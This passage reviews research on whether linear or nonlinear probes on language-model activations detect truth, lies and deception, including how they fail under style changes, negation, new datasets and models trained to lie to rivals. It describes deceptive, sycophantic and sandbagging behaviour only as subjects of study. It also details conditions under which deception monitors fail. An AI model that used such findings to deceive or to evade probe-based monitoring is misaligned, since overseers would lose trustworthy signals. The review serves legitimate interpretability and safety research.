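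A nonlinear signal could have remained after the removal. In the earlier example of two classes that differ only in spread, adding a small mean shift and then removing it would return a linear probe's score to 0.5 but hardly change a nonlinear probe's.

Training a nonlinear classifier after the removal would settle the matter, but Lee, Seo and Lim don't report doing so. The only classifier they name for this test is unpenalized logistic regression.

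In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) erased the truth direction in five models with a method trained to defeat linear classifiers, and the AUROC fell from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5. They also report no nonlinear test after erasure, but they draw a narrower conclusion. They point out that the result can't show how many dimensions the signal occupies, because erasing one direction is enough to defeat linear probes.

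A second erasure method trains a linear classifier, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats. After 32 rounds, a linear probe still reached 0.75 on Qwen2-7B and 0.58 on GPT-2, so removing 32 directions can leave more linear information than removing one.

### Comparisons with nonlinear classifiers

Running a nonlinear classifier on the intact activations is a fairer test, because it can use the mean shift and any other structure present. If truth had a substantial curved component, the nonlinear classifier should outperform a linear one. In the experiments of Lee, Seo and Lim, the scores of the neural network and the penalised logistic regression differed by at most 0.002 in each of the nine combinations, and their averages were identical.

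This is much better evidence for linearity than the removal experiment, but the linear probe already scores 0.952, which leaves little room for a curved boundary to improve on it. A network trained on a few thousand examples with 4,000 coordinates each may also miss a weak nonlinear pattern. Researchers could check this by planting a known nonlinear feature in the activations and seeing whether the network finds it. The result also applies only to prepared answers, and Lee, Seo and Lim acknowledge a study of freely generated text in which neural networks beat linear probes.

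They also tried 12 more complex designs. Eleven of these can be scored on the dataset they were trained on, and they reached between 0.68 and 0.89, well below the simple linear probe. (The twelfth aligns one dataset with another, so it has no such score.) Most of the 12 do not apply a flexible classifier to the full activations. They first reduce the activations to a small summary, such as 12 numbers that describe how the length of the vector changes across layers, and then usually apply logistic regression. Their low scores therefore mainly show that these summaries discard useful information, rather than that complex classifiers perform worse.

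One design also raises doubts about the tuning. A logistic regression on the joined activations of three layers, including the middle one, scored 0.870, while the middle layer alone scored 0.941. Since the joined activations contain everything in the middle layer, a well-tuned probe should have done at least about as well.

Cho and colleagues compared more geometric methods on TruthfulQA, using nine models. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an example according to the most similar training examples, and a kernel classifier can draw a curved boundary. They describe all their methods as within 0.02 of a linear probe, but their detailed results show somewhat larger gaps, of up to 0.03 for these two and 0.05 for a third method. The gaps favour linearity, because the kernel classifier did worse than the linear probe on all nine models, and nearest neighbours did better on only one, by 0.002.

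The method that did best overall was even simpler than logistic regression. It computes the average activation of the correct answers, μ₁, and of the incorrect ones, μ₀, and assigns a new answer h to whichever is closer. The boundary is flat, because the squared length of h cancels when one squared distance is subtracted from the other:

|h − μ₀|² − |h − μ₁|² = 2h · (μ₁ − μ₀) + |μ₀|² − |μ₁|²

This is a difference-of-means probe with its threshold halfway between the two averages. Giving each class two or three centres instead of one worsened the results on Qwen2-7B, which counts against the idea that true or false answers form several separate clusters. A classifier that allows the classes to have different spreads, and so has a curved boundary, scored 0.921 on the same model, compared with 0.910 for logistic regression. That gain is small relative to the variation between test runs, but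 a nonlinear feature would produce this kind of difference.

Cho and colleagues ran all these comparisons after reducing each activation to eight dimensions with partial least squares, which is a serious weakness. Partial least squares looks for directions that have a high covariance with the label, and for a two-valued label, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the two class means. The method is therefore unlikely to keep a coordinate on which true and false answers have the same average, which is where a purely nonlinear feature would be. The kernel classifier may have found no curved structure because the reduction had already removed it. Lee, Seo and Lim gave their neural network the whole activation, so their result is stronger evidence.

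### How many dimensions does truth need?

Even if the boundary is flat, models may represent truth along one direction or several. Cho and colleagues varied the number of dimensions that partial least squares keeps, in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The best number was always between two and eight. For GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.718 with one dimension, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32.

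Information about truth may still occupy more than eight dimensions. When labels are limited, each extra dimension gives a probe another chance to fit noise, so scores can fall even if the added dimensions contain something useful. For nine of the 11 models, the best score in this experiment was 0.02 to 0.07 lower than the headline score of the model's probe. Some of the signal may therefore lie outside the few dimensions that worked best, although differences in procedure could also contribute to the gap.

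Cho and colleagues rely more on a causal test with five models. They learned a rotation of the activations so that swapping the first k coordinates between a correct and an incorrect answer should reverse the prediction, and repeated this for different values of k. The swap worked best with one to five dimensions, which they treat as an upper bound on the size of the causal mechanism.

There are two reasons for caution. The swapping was done on stored activations and its effect was measured on a classifier's prediction, so the test shows which dimensions the classifier depends on, not which ones the language model uses. The curves were also nearly flat. In every model, a single dimension scored within about 0.01 of the best, so the results are as compatible with one dimension as with five.

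Steering tests whether the language model itself uses the probe's direction. When Cho and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen2-7B along that direction as it answered TruthfulQA questions, its error rate moved from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. A random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. In five other models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10 points. It was weakest in Gemma-2-2B, where a control direction at right angles to the probe's moved the error rate by 4.5 points the other way. Cho and colleagues scored answers with a simple word count, marking an answer correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. Overall, these results support the claim that the models use the direction, but the effect is modest.

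Vicidomini defends the stronger claim that truth has one dimension when the model knows the facts. The evidence comes from pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the sentences share, and the main direction of these differences serves as the truth axis. Each sentence ends with a full stop, so both have the same last token. Without the full stop, the axis reflects the difference between the words themselves, and even the model's input layer, which has not yet processed the sentence, seems to hold some information about truth.

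Vicidomini then made seven attempts to find richer structure in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

- A score based on the angle in a plane of two directions reached 0.928, compared with 0.938 for the single axis.
- Following the position along the axis through all layers gave 0.923, again compared with 0.938.
- A second version of this test, with different measurements and harder facts, gave 0.642 against 0.627.
- Fitting a separate axis at each layer and combining them gave 0.646 against 0.627.
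- The angle by itself was close to useless, with scores from 0.504 to 0.584.
- The distance from the origin did no better, at 0.543 to 0.560.
- In three dimensions, true and false statements overlapped and did not form separate clumps.

These failures rule out some specific ideas, including Vicidomini's earlier proposal, now retracted, that truth is a kind of rotation. They are much weaker evidence against nonlinear features in general, because nearly all the attempts use only one to three coordinates per layer, derived from the same main directions, and none applies a neural network or a kernel classifier to the full activation. The last three attempts only describe the data and don't train a classifier.

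The same experiments also give a reason to doubt that truth lies along a single dimension. An ordinary linear probe on the full activation beat the axis every time, with 0.989 against 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, 0.854 against 0.792 on a harder set, and 0.841 against 0.638 on a mixture of two datasets. So there is useful information off the axis that a linear probe can use. Vicidomini attributes part of the gap to facts that the model doesn't know, and reports that within each family of models the gap shrinks as knowledge grows. In the figures for 14 models, this holds for the two Llama models, but in the Gemma and Granite pairs the model that knew more had the larger gap.

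### One direction per dataset?

The large gap on mixed data suggests that different material has different truth directions. Lee, Seo and Lim measured this directly by comparing mean shifts. The shifts from two halves of TruthfulQA, which had different categories of question, pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.85. Shifts from different datasets were close to perpendicular, with an average similarity of 0.12, though this is still well above the 0.013 expected of random directions.

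This may be partly because the datasets' labels mean different things. In TruthfulQA, a wrong answer is usually a popular misconception, while in FaithDial it is a reply that departs from a given source text. A model could represent both properties linearly but in different directions.

Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets of questions and claims, depending on the model. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters, all of them instruction-tuned. The small GPT-2 models barely improved. The gain in the larger models suggests that the datasets share some linear structure, which training on TruthfulQA alone fails to isolate.

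Scores drop again in the free-generation setting, where the probe judges answers that the model wrote itself. On multiple-choice questions, the score of Cho and colleagues' detector for Qwen2-7B fell from 0.957 on prepared answers to 0.688 on the model's own. In a small test by Lee, Seo and Lim, the mean shift computed from prepared TruthfulQA answers scored 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written. It was almost perpendicular to the mean shift computed from the written answers, with a cosine of −0.095. The close match between linear and nonlinear probes was therefore found on prepared answers, and the truth direction found there may be of little use for judging what a model writes.

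## Why do linear truth probes fail on new data?

A linear probe may fail on new data because it needed a nonlinear boundary or because it learned the wrong linear one. Researchers can check by training another linear probe with some of the new data included and testing it on the rest. If it succeeds, a linear boundary was good enough and the problem was the original training data. If it fails but a nonlinear probe trained on the same examples succeeds, either the boundary needs to be nonlinear or the nonlinear probe has computed an answer that the model never had. If both fail, the model may not hold the information at that layer and token, or there may have been too few examples to find it.

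### When two labels coincide in training

One of the earliest reported failures involved a nonlinear probe. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA-30B. The first was a four-layer neural network, trained on affirmative statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. It did well on new subjects, but five of the six probes did worse than chance on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Even with 550 labelled negations about companies in the training data, the probes did poorly on negated scientific facts. The second kind, contrast-consistent search, had an accuracy of 50% to 57%, where chance is 50%. It made little difference whether that probe was linear or a small network.

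The general and polarity-sensitive truth directions described by Bürger and colleagues explain why more flexible classifiers didn't help. Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements equally well, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can learn from those statements alone which direction will still work on negated ones.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tracked the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, a linear probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but in the middle layers it worked on both. The polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer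 7, compared with about 10% for the general direction. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The two-direction account may therefore describe one stage of the model's computation. Testing a probe only on the kind of data it was trained on does not reveal whether its layer is too early.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network directly on negated statements, and it separated true from false about as well as on the affirmative originals. So the information is available in negated sentences, and the earlier probes failed because of what they had learned.

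The same problem can make a model seem to no longer represent the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user, either an ally or a rival, then asks for the bit. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each trial randomly assigns letters to the two answers, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

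| User | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The argument then has three steps:

1. On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a probe to predict the bit on these trials is therefore exactly the same procedure as training it to predict the prescribed answer.
2. On rival trials, the two are always opposite. If the probe has an AUROC of a for the bit, it has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.
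3. A score near 0 for the bit is thus also a near-perfect score for the prescribed answer. It doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the bit.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, linear probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while those trained on both kinds scored 1.000. In earlier layers, even the ally-only probes could rank the bit correctly, much as in the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues.

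Training a neural network on ally trials would have left the same ambiguity, since its labels would have been identical too. Training it on both kinds of trial would have made the result harder to interpret, because a network could compute the bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role even if the model no longer represented the bit itself. A linear probe can't combine two features in this way, as in the earlier example with "correct" and "incorrect", so its perfect score shows that the activation contains the bit in linear form.

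This result has limits. The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy retained from the prompt. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a linear probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, but no model in that variant lied reliably. In the main game, pushing Gemma's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful, so there's little sign that the model uses that direction. The biggest practical difficulty is that this remedy needs labelled examples of deception, which may be unavailable for a model that has never been caught lying.

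### Narrow styles and prompts

Linear probes can also fail because their training data is too uniform. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using system prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. On the original data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When Kumar changed the style of the material in eight ways, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the largest. When the training data included four of the styles, linear probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four, which shows that the signal was still linearly separable after the change of style.

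Kumar compared four accounts of how these models represent deception:

- It lies along a single direction, so a probe trained on one kind of deception should transfer to others.
- It occupies a subspace, which takes several directions to describe.
- It fills a cone, a set of directions whose positive mixtures also signal deception.
- The probe really detects entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token.

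The entropy account did worst, since probe scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with entropy, and removing entropy's contribution lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. Kumar also rejected the single-direction account, partly because probes transferred badly between kinds of deception and partly because the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Using five components raised the AUROC to between 0.91 and 0.99.

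The failure to transfer is better evidence than the component scores, because the direction of greatest variation may not be the one that best separates honest from deceptive answers. An ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, had already scored at least 0.998 on the same kind of data. No individual kind of deception formed a statistically significant subspace, and Kumar concludes that the signal is spread over many weak features. Structures other than a cone could also explain each of these results.

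The probes may also be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. About 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instructions given to the model while training the probe explained about 70% of the variation in the probe's performance.

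Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally trials alone for each of 14 versions of the system prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one further version and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. On one version, the new probe and the unchanged one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so validation on those trials could not have shown which would work on rival trials, where they scored 0.080 and 0.986.

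Asking the model to judge a statement changes the truth direction that a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues placed "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements and "Answer:" after them. The resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements, although differently worded questions gave similar directions. The question also improved transfer in some cases. Linear probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to factual statements without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. One possible reason is that the question makes the model compute its answer in advance, and the probe detects that answer. It would then again be unclear whether the probe tracks the truth or the model's upcoming output.

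A probe that tracks belief should sometimes respond to context, though, because a premise can give the model a good reason to change its estimate. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) studied how a probe's reading of a statement responds to preceding sentences that support or contradict it.

One remedy is to make the probe less flexible. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that the directions a probe weights most heavily often encode surface features of its training data. A language model examined the highest- and lowest-scoring examples on each principal component and judged whether they pointed to deception in a way that would generalize to other data. Restricting the probe to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap to an ideal selection on a test about insider trading and 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

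A nonlinear boundary doesn't seem to help much even when the probe doesn't have to transfer to new data. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover reports that a difference-of-means direction matched logistic regression and neural networks trained on the same data, which came from models that had chosen to deceive without being told to. Within each scenario, the direction's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.97 across four models.

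### When the signal itself gets weaker

Better training data did not fix every failure. Haller and colleagues altered statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning, by adding typos and stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on each altered version, so their results measure how well true and false statements can still be separated rather than how well an old probe transfers.

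All the methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B. Their scores fell as the text became less predictable to the model. The standardised slope of this decline was −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for a three-layer neural network, so the network was no more robust. Scores fell faster, with a slope of −0.64, for a method that prompts the model for a verdict and reads off the probability of "true".

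Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge itself is brittle. But a misspelled name may instead leave the model unsure which city the sentence is about, and then its belief should weaken too. When they looked only at multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, the decline was about as steep. However, the model had answered the original questions, so this doesn't show that it understood the altered ones. Translation is harder to explain this way, because it lowered the scores without making the text less predictable, though errors by the translation software could account for some of that drop.

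Linear probes fail on harder tasks for a mixture of reasons. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", with a list of five cities. A linear probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so a different flat boundary recovered much of what the first probe had missed. On arithmetic with three operations, even a probe trained on the same task reached only 0.59 with a prompt about whether the equation was correct. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' own answers, so the models may have been unable to identify the correct equations.

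A nonlinear probe also has a good chance of helping with arithmetic. Suppose a model stores the correct result of a sum in one coordinate and the stated result in another, so that the equation is true when the two are equal. Poulis and colleagues made false equations by moving the result up or down by a random number from 1 to 10, so the false equations lie on both sides of the true ones. The two classes then have about the same average activation, and a linear probe can barely separate them. A nonlinear probe could check whether the two coordinates match, although the model may never have made that comparison itself. Poulis and colleagues tested only linear probes and acknowledge that a nonlinear encoding remains possible.

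### Several kinds of truth

A model may also have more than one truth-like feature. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that some directions in a model separate true from false statements for many kinds of truth, while others do so for only one. They tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements whose truth depended on definitions, empirical facts, logic, a work of fiction, or common ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these kinds generally transferred well to the others.

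The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did about as badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that dataset, the user expects a false statement, so a true one is labeled a lie, unlike in the factual datasets. However, a single linear probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one.

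This success in both settings counts against the strict versions of the single-direction and additivity claims. If true and false statements differed by the same vector in both settings, any linear probe that ranked true statements higher in ordinary prompts would also rank them higher under the dishonest persona, where the label is reversed. The vector must therefore depend on the setting. A flat boundary could still classify statements correctly in both settings.

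Ying and colleagues could account for the pattern of transfer by comparing the directions of the probes. Ordinary cosine similarity treats all coordinates alike, although activations barely vary along most directions. They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of all activations in the test data. For example, the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the Mahalanobis version is about 0.83, because the first coordinate dominates both scores.

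This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, it always explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test dataset ranks its statements almost perfectly, so another probe with closely matching scores will also do well. The measure can help explain why a probe failed, but it can't be used to predict failure on unlabelled data, because training the comparison probe requires labels from the new dataset.

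A low ordinary cosine is therefore also weak evidence of separate truth features. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that linear classifiers for different tasks had little in common, and that sparse versions used almost entirely different coordinates. The classifiers also failed to transfer between tasks, which is stronger evidence of separate features. Mixtures of several probes did not solve the problem, probably because the activations from different tasks formed separate clusters. A flexible classifier can learn a boundary for each cluster it has seen, but that may not help with a cluster from a new task.

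Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions more directly by training a linear probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked well in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

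The general direction may not be a single feature that the model uses. In a steering test on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction could be a sum of specific ones. If so, a probe trained on many domains could succeed on all of them without finding anything that carries over to a new domain. But Cho and colleagues saw an improvement on datasets left out of training, which suggests that at least some of the structure is shared.

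Fine-tuning a model into a chat assistant can also make these features less similar. Probes trained on the factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.59 in the chat version.

Most probes also assume that every statement is either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested this assumption on 16 models by including statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about. Ordinary probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when the procedure allowed them to assign neither label.

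Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither, using all the tokens in a sentence, and combines their scores. It transferred better to new topics than the two-way probes and a three-way linear probe that used only the last token, so both the extra category and the extra tokens may have helped. They leave open whether nonlinear probes would do even better.

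Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood span more than one dimension because the learned directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. But a model with a single truth direction could produce the same result. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for invented ones, while the second is 1 if the model recognises the names and 0 if it doesn't. The three kinds of statement then lie at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The flat boundary that separates true statements from the rest by the widest margin has weights along (1, 1), and the one for false statements has weights along (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, although truth and falsehood are exact opposites on the first coordinate. The example is simplified, since the invented statements in the real activations didn't reliably fall halfway between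 true and false.

### Can any probe define truth?

Abel Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe of any shape can capture truth exactly if the language is rich enough to describe the probe. He adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which implies that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all of its own sentences. For example, a probe would misclassify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE," because the sentence is true exactly when the probe scores it as false.

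- If the probe's verdict is TRUE, the sentence describes the verdict incorrectly. It is therefore false, and the probe is wrong.
- If the probe's verdict is FALSE, the sentence describes the verdict correctly. It is therefore true, and the probe is wrong again.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 gives some paradoxical sentences a consistent score, but not all. "This sentence is not true" can score 0.5, since a score of x implies a score of 1 − x, and the two are equal at 0.5. "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 makes it plainly true, which requires a score of 1, and any other score makes it plainly false, which requires a score of 0.

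Jansma also tried such sentences on a small linear probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 ordinary sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to the self-contradicting ones. It also classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone wasn't the cause. The experiment only illustrates the argument, which would hold whatever scores the probe gave.

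The argument is sound, but it applies to a neural network as much as to a linear probe, so it gives no reason to prefer a nonlinear boundary. It also doesn't produce a sentence that no probe can classify. Once the first probe has produced its output, the sentence about that probe is either true or false, and a second probe could classify it correctly.

The argument does not limit a probe's accuracy on ordinary factual claims. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whatever the probe's verdict, so a correct verdict leads to no contradiction. A probe for latent knowledge also targets the model's beliefs, not truth itself. The model usually has no information about a classifier attached to it, so the probe may be correct to report that the model has no belief about Jansma's sentence. Jansma agrees that truth probes can still help people understand models and notice misaligned behaviour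 early.

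## Do nonlinear classifiers find knowledge that linear probes miss?

Nonlinear classifiers sometimes detect wrong answers and lies better than linear probes, usually by a few hundredths of AUROC and occasionally by as much as 0.10. It is less clear that they find knowledge that linear probes miss. A flexible classifier can combine pieces of information that the model stores separately, in which case part of the answer comes from the classifier rather than the model. The largest gain on factual questions comes from a test in which this could easily have happened.

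### How a probe bends its boundary

A neural-network probe puts at least one hidden layer between the activation h and the score. With a single hidden layer, the score is

s(h) = w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each hidden unit is a small linear probe that contributes only on one side of its own flat boundary, so the overall boundary can bend wherever a unit switches on. Two units are enough for the earlier agreement example, where the activation is (c, t) and the label is c × t. The score ReLU(c + t) + ReLU(−c − t) − 1 equals 1 when c and t agree and −1 when they differ.

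A simpler way to get a nonlinear boundary is to use several linear probes and flag an activation if any of them flags it. The combined boundary then has corners. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a single linear probe with 16 nonlinear probes combined by the same rule. It uses the probes' scores to train models to be less harmful, and the two detectors led to similar results.

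A kernel probe compares a new activation with the training examples h₁, h₂ and so on:

s(h) = α₁k(h₁, h) + α₂k(h₂, h) + … + b

The function k measures similarity, and training sets the weights α. A common choice is k(hᵢ, h) = exp(−γ|hᵢ − h|²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If true statements lie near a centre and false ones surround them, this probe can give high scores near the centre and low scores everywhere else. Cho and colleagues found that a kernel probe did no better than a linear one, but they had first reduced the activations to eight dimensions.

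A polynomial probe adds products of coordinates to the linear score:

s(h) = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖhᵢhⱼhₖ + …

The second sum runs over pairs of coordinates and the third over triples. The agreement example needs only one of these terms, the product of c and t.

### Adding curvature only when it is needed

The difficulty with polynomials is their size. An activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 coordinates, so there would be about 29 million weights for pairs and 155 billion for triples. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid this by building the term of degree k from only 64 learned directions:

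λ₁(u₁ · h)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂ · h)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · h)ᵏ

This form can still express products. For example, ct = ¼(c + t)² − ¼(c − t)², which uses two directions, c + t and c − t. A degree-five probe in this form has about 1.4 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

They train the polynomial's terms one at a time, starting with an ordinary linear probe. They freeze its weights, train the quadratic term to improve on it, freeze that too, and continue up to degree five. Cutting the polynomial off at any degree therefore leaves a working classifier, and cutting it off after the first degree leaves the original linear probe.

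The polynomial probe can use more computation on difficult cases. It computes the linear score first and converts it to a probability. With a threshold of 0.1, it stops if the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise adds the quadratic term and checks again. On Gemma-3-27B, this procedure often did as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

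Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on detecting harmful prompts rather than truth. The table gives F1 scores on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to evade safety filters. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Polynomial of degree five |
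|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points, but its accuracy gain was close to ten points for some types of harm, such as requests for private information about a person. Part of what the extra terms learn seems to be specific to the training data. The polynomial for Qwen3-30B beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training set, but that gain almost disappeared on the separate test set.

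In three transfer tests with Gemma, the polynomial scored 0.5, 2.8 and 11.4 F1 points higher than the linear probe. The largest gain was on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts with a different standard for what counts as harmful, where the polynomial scored 57.7 and the linear probe 46.3. The polynomial caught more of the toxic prompts (82% instead of 79%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones (8% instead of 12.5%). Changing the linear probe's threshold could not do both, so the difference in F1 doesn't just reflect a threshold that suited the new data better.

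### A neural network that judges the model's own answers

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a nonlinear advantage on factual questions. Three small chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, each answered 20,000 training questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. They answered each question 32 times with some randomness, so that many questions had both correct and wrong answers. An automatic comparison with the reference answer determined which were correct.

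A probe trained directly on these labels might learn shortcuts. If the model's wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, the probe can do fairly well by detecting length. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. They balanced the four possible cases:

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
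|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | 1 |
| Correct | "False" | 0 |
| Wrong | "True" | 0 |
| Wrong | "False" | 1 |

Every answer appears once with each word, so neither the answer alone nor the word alone gives any information about the label.

The nonlinear probe was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units, which took the activation at the appended word as input. The linear probes were logistic regression, difference of means and linear discriminant analysis. Bhandari and colleagues trained all the probes only on TriviaQA, then tested them without retraining on new TriviaQA questions, on HaluEval, and on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. Each cell below gives the network's AUROC, then the AUROC of the best linear probe on that test.

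| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.759 / 0.711 | 0.745 / 0.703 | 0.653 / 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.633 | 0.678 / 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.732 / 0.632 | 0.678 / 0.671 | 0.573 / 0.672 |

On TriviaQA, the network led by 0.05 to 0.10. It also led in five of the six transfer tests, although two of these leads were small (0.007 for Qwen on HaluEval and 0.016 for Llama on PopQA).

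The exception is Qwen on PopQA, where all three linear probes beat the network and difference of means beat it by 0.10. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that faulty labels are the cause. When a name in the question was ambiguous, the models often asked which person it meant, and the automatic comparison counted this as wrong. Such requests made up about 16% of Qwen's answers on PopQA but only about 1% on TriviaQA. This can't be the whole explanation, because they made up about 22% of Llama's PopQA answers, and the network still beat the linear probes there.

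These experiments also address an objection from Lee, Seo and Lim, who found that most of an apparent nonlinear advantage disappeared once they estimated the covariance matrix better. Discriminant analysis did poorly here too with 20,000 training examples. Using the full training set (643,000 examples for Gemma and 1.22 million for each of the others) closed 41% of the gap to the network for Llama and 25% for Qwen, and shrinkage added almost nothing after that. The example counts overstate the amount of independent data because up to 32 answers share a question. But Bhandari and colleagues also tuned the shrinkage on new questions, which would have revealed a noisy covariance estimate, and this raised the TriviaQA score by less than 0.01, so the remaining gap needs another explanation.

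The balanced labels seemed to help with transfer. Bhandari and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict plain correctness from the last token of the answer, with no appended word. It did slightly better on TriviaQA for Gemma and clearly better for Llama, but worse in five of the six transfer tests. For Gemma on HaluEval, it scored 0.654, compared with 0.745 for the network trained on balanced labels. They attribute the worse transfer to shortcuts that work only on TriviaQA. However, the two networks also read different tokens, and the appended word may prompt the model to evaluate its answer. Poulis and colleagues found that linear probes showed a similar improvement in transfer when they asked the model whether a statement was correct.

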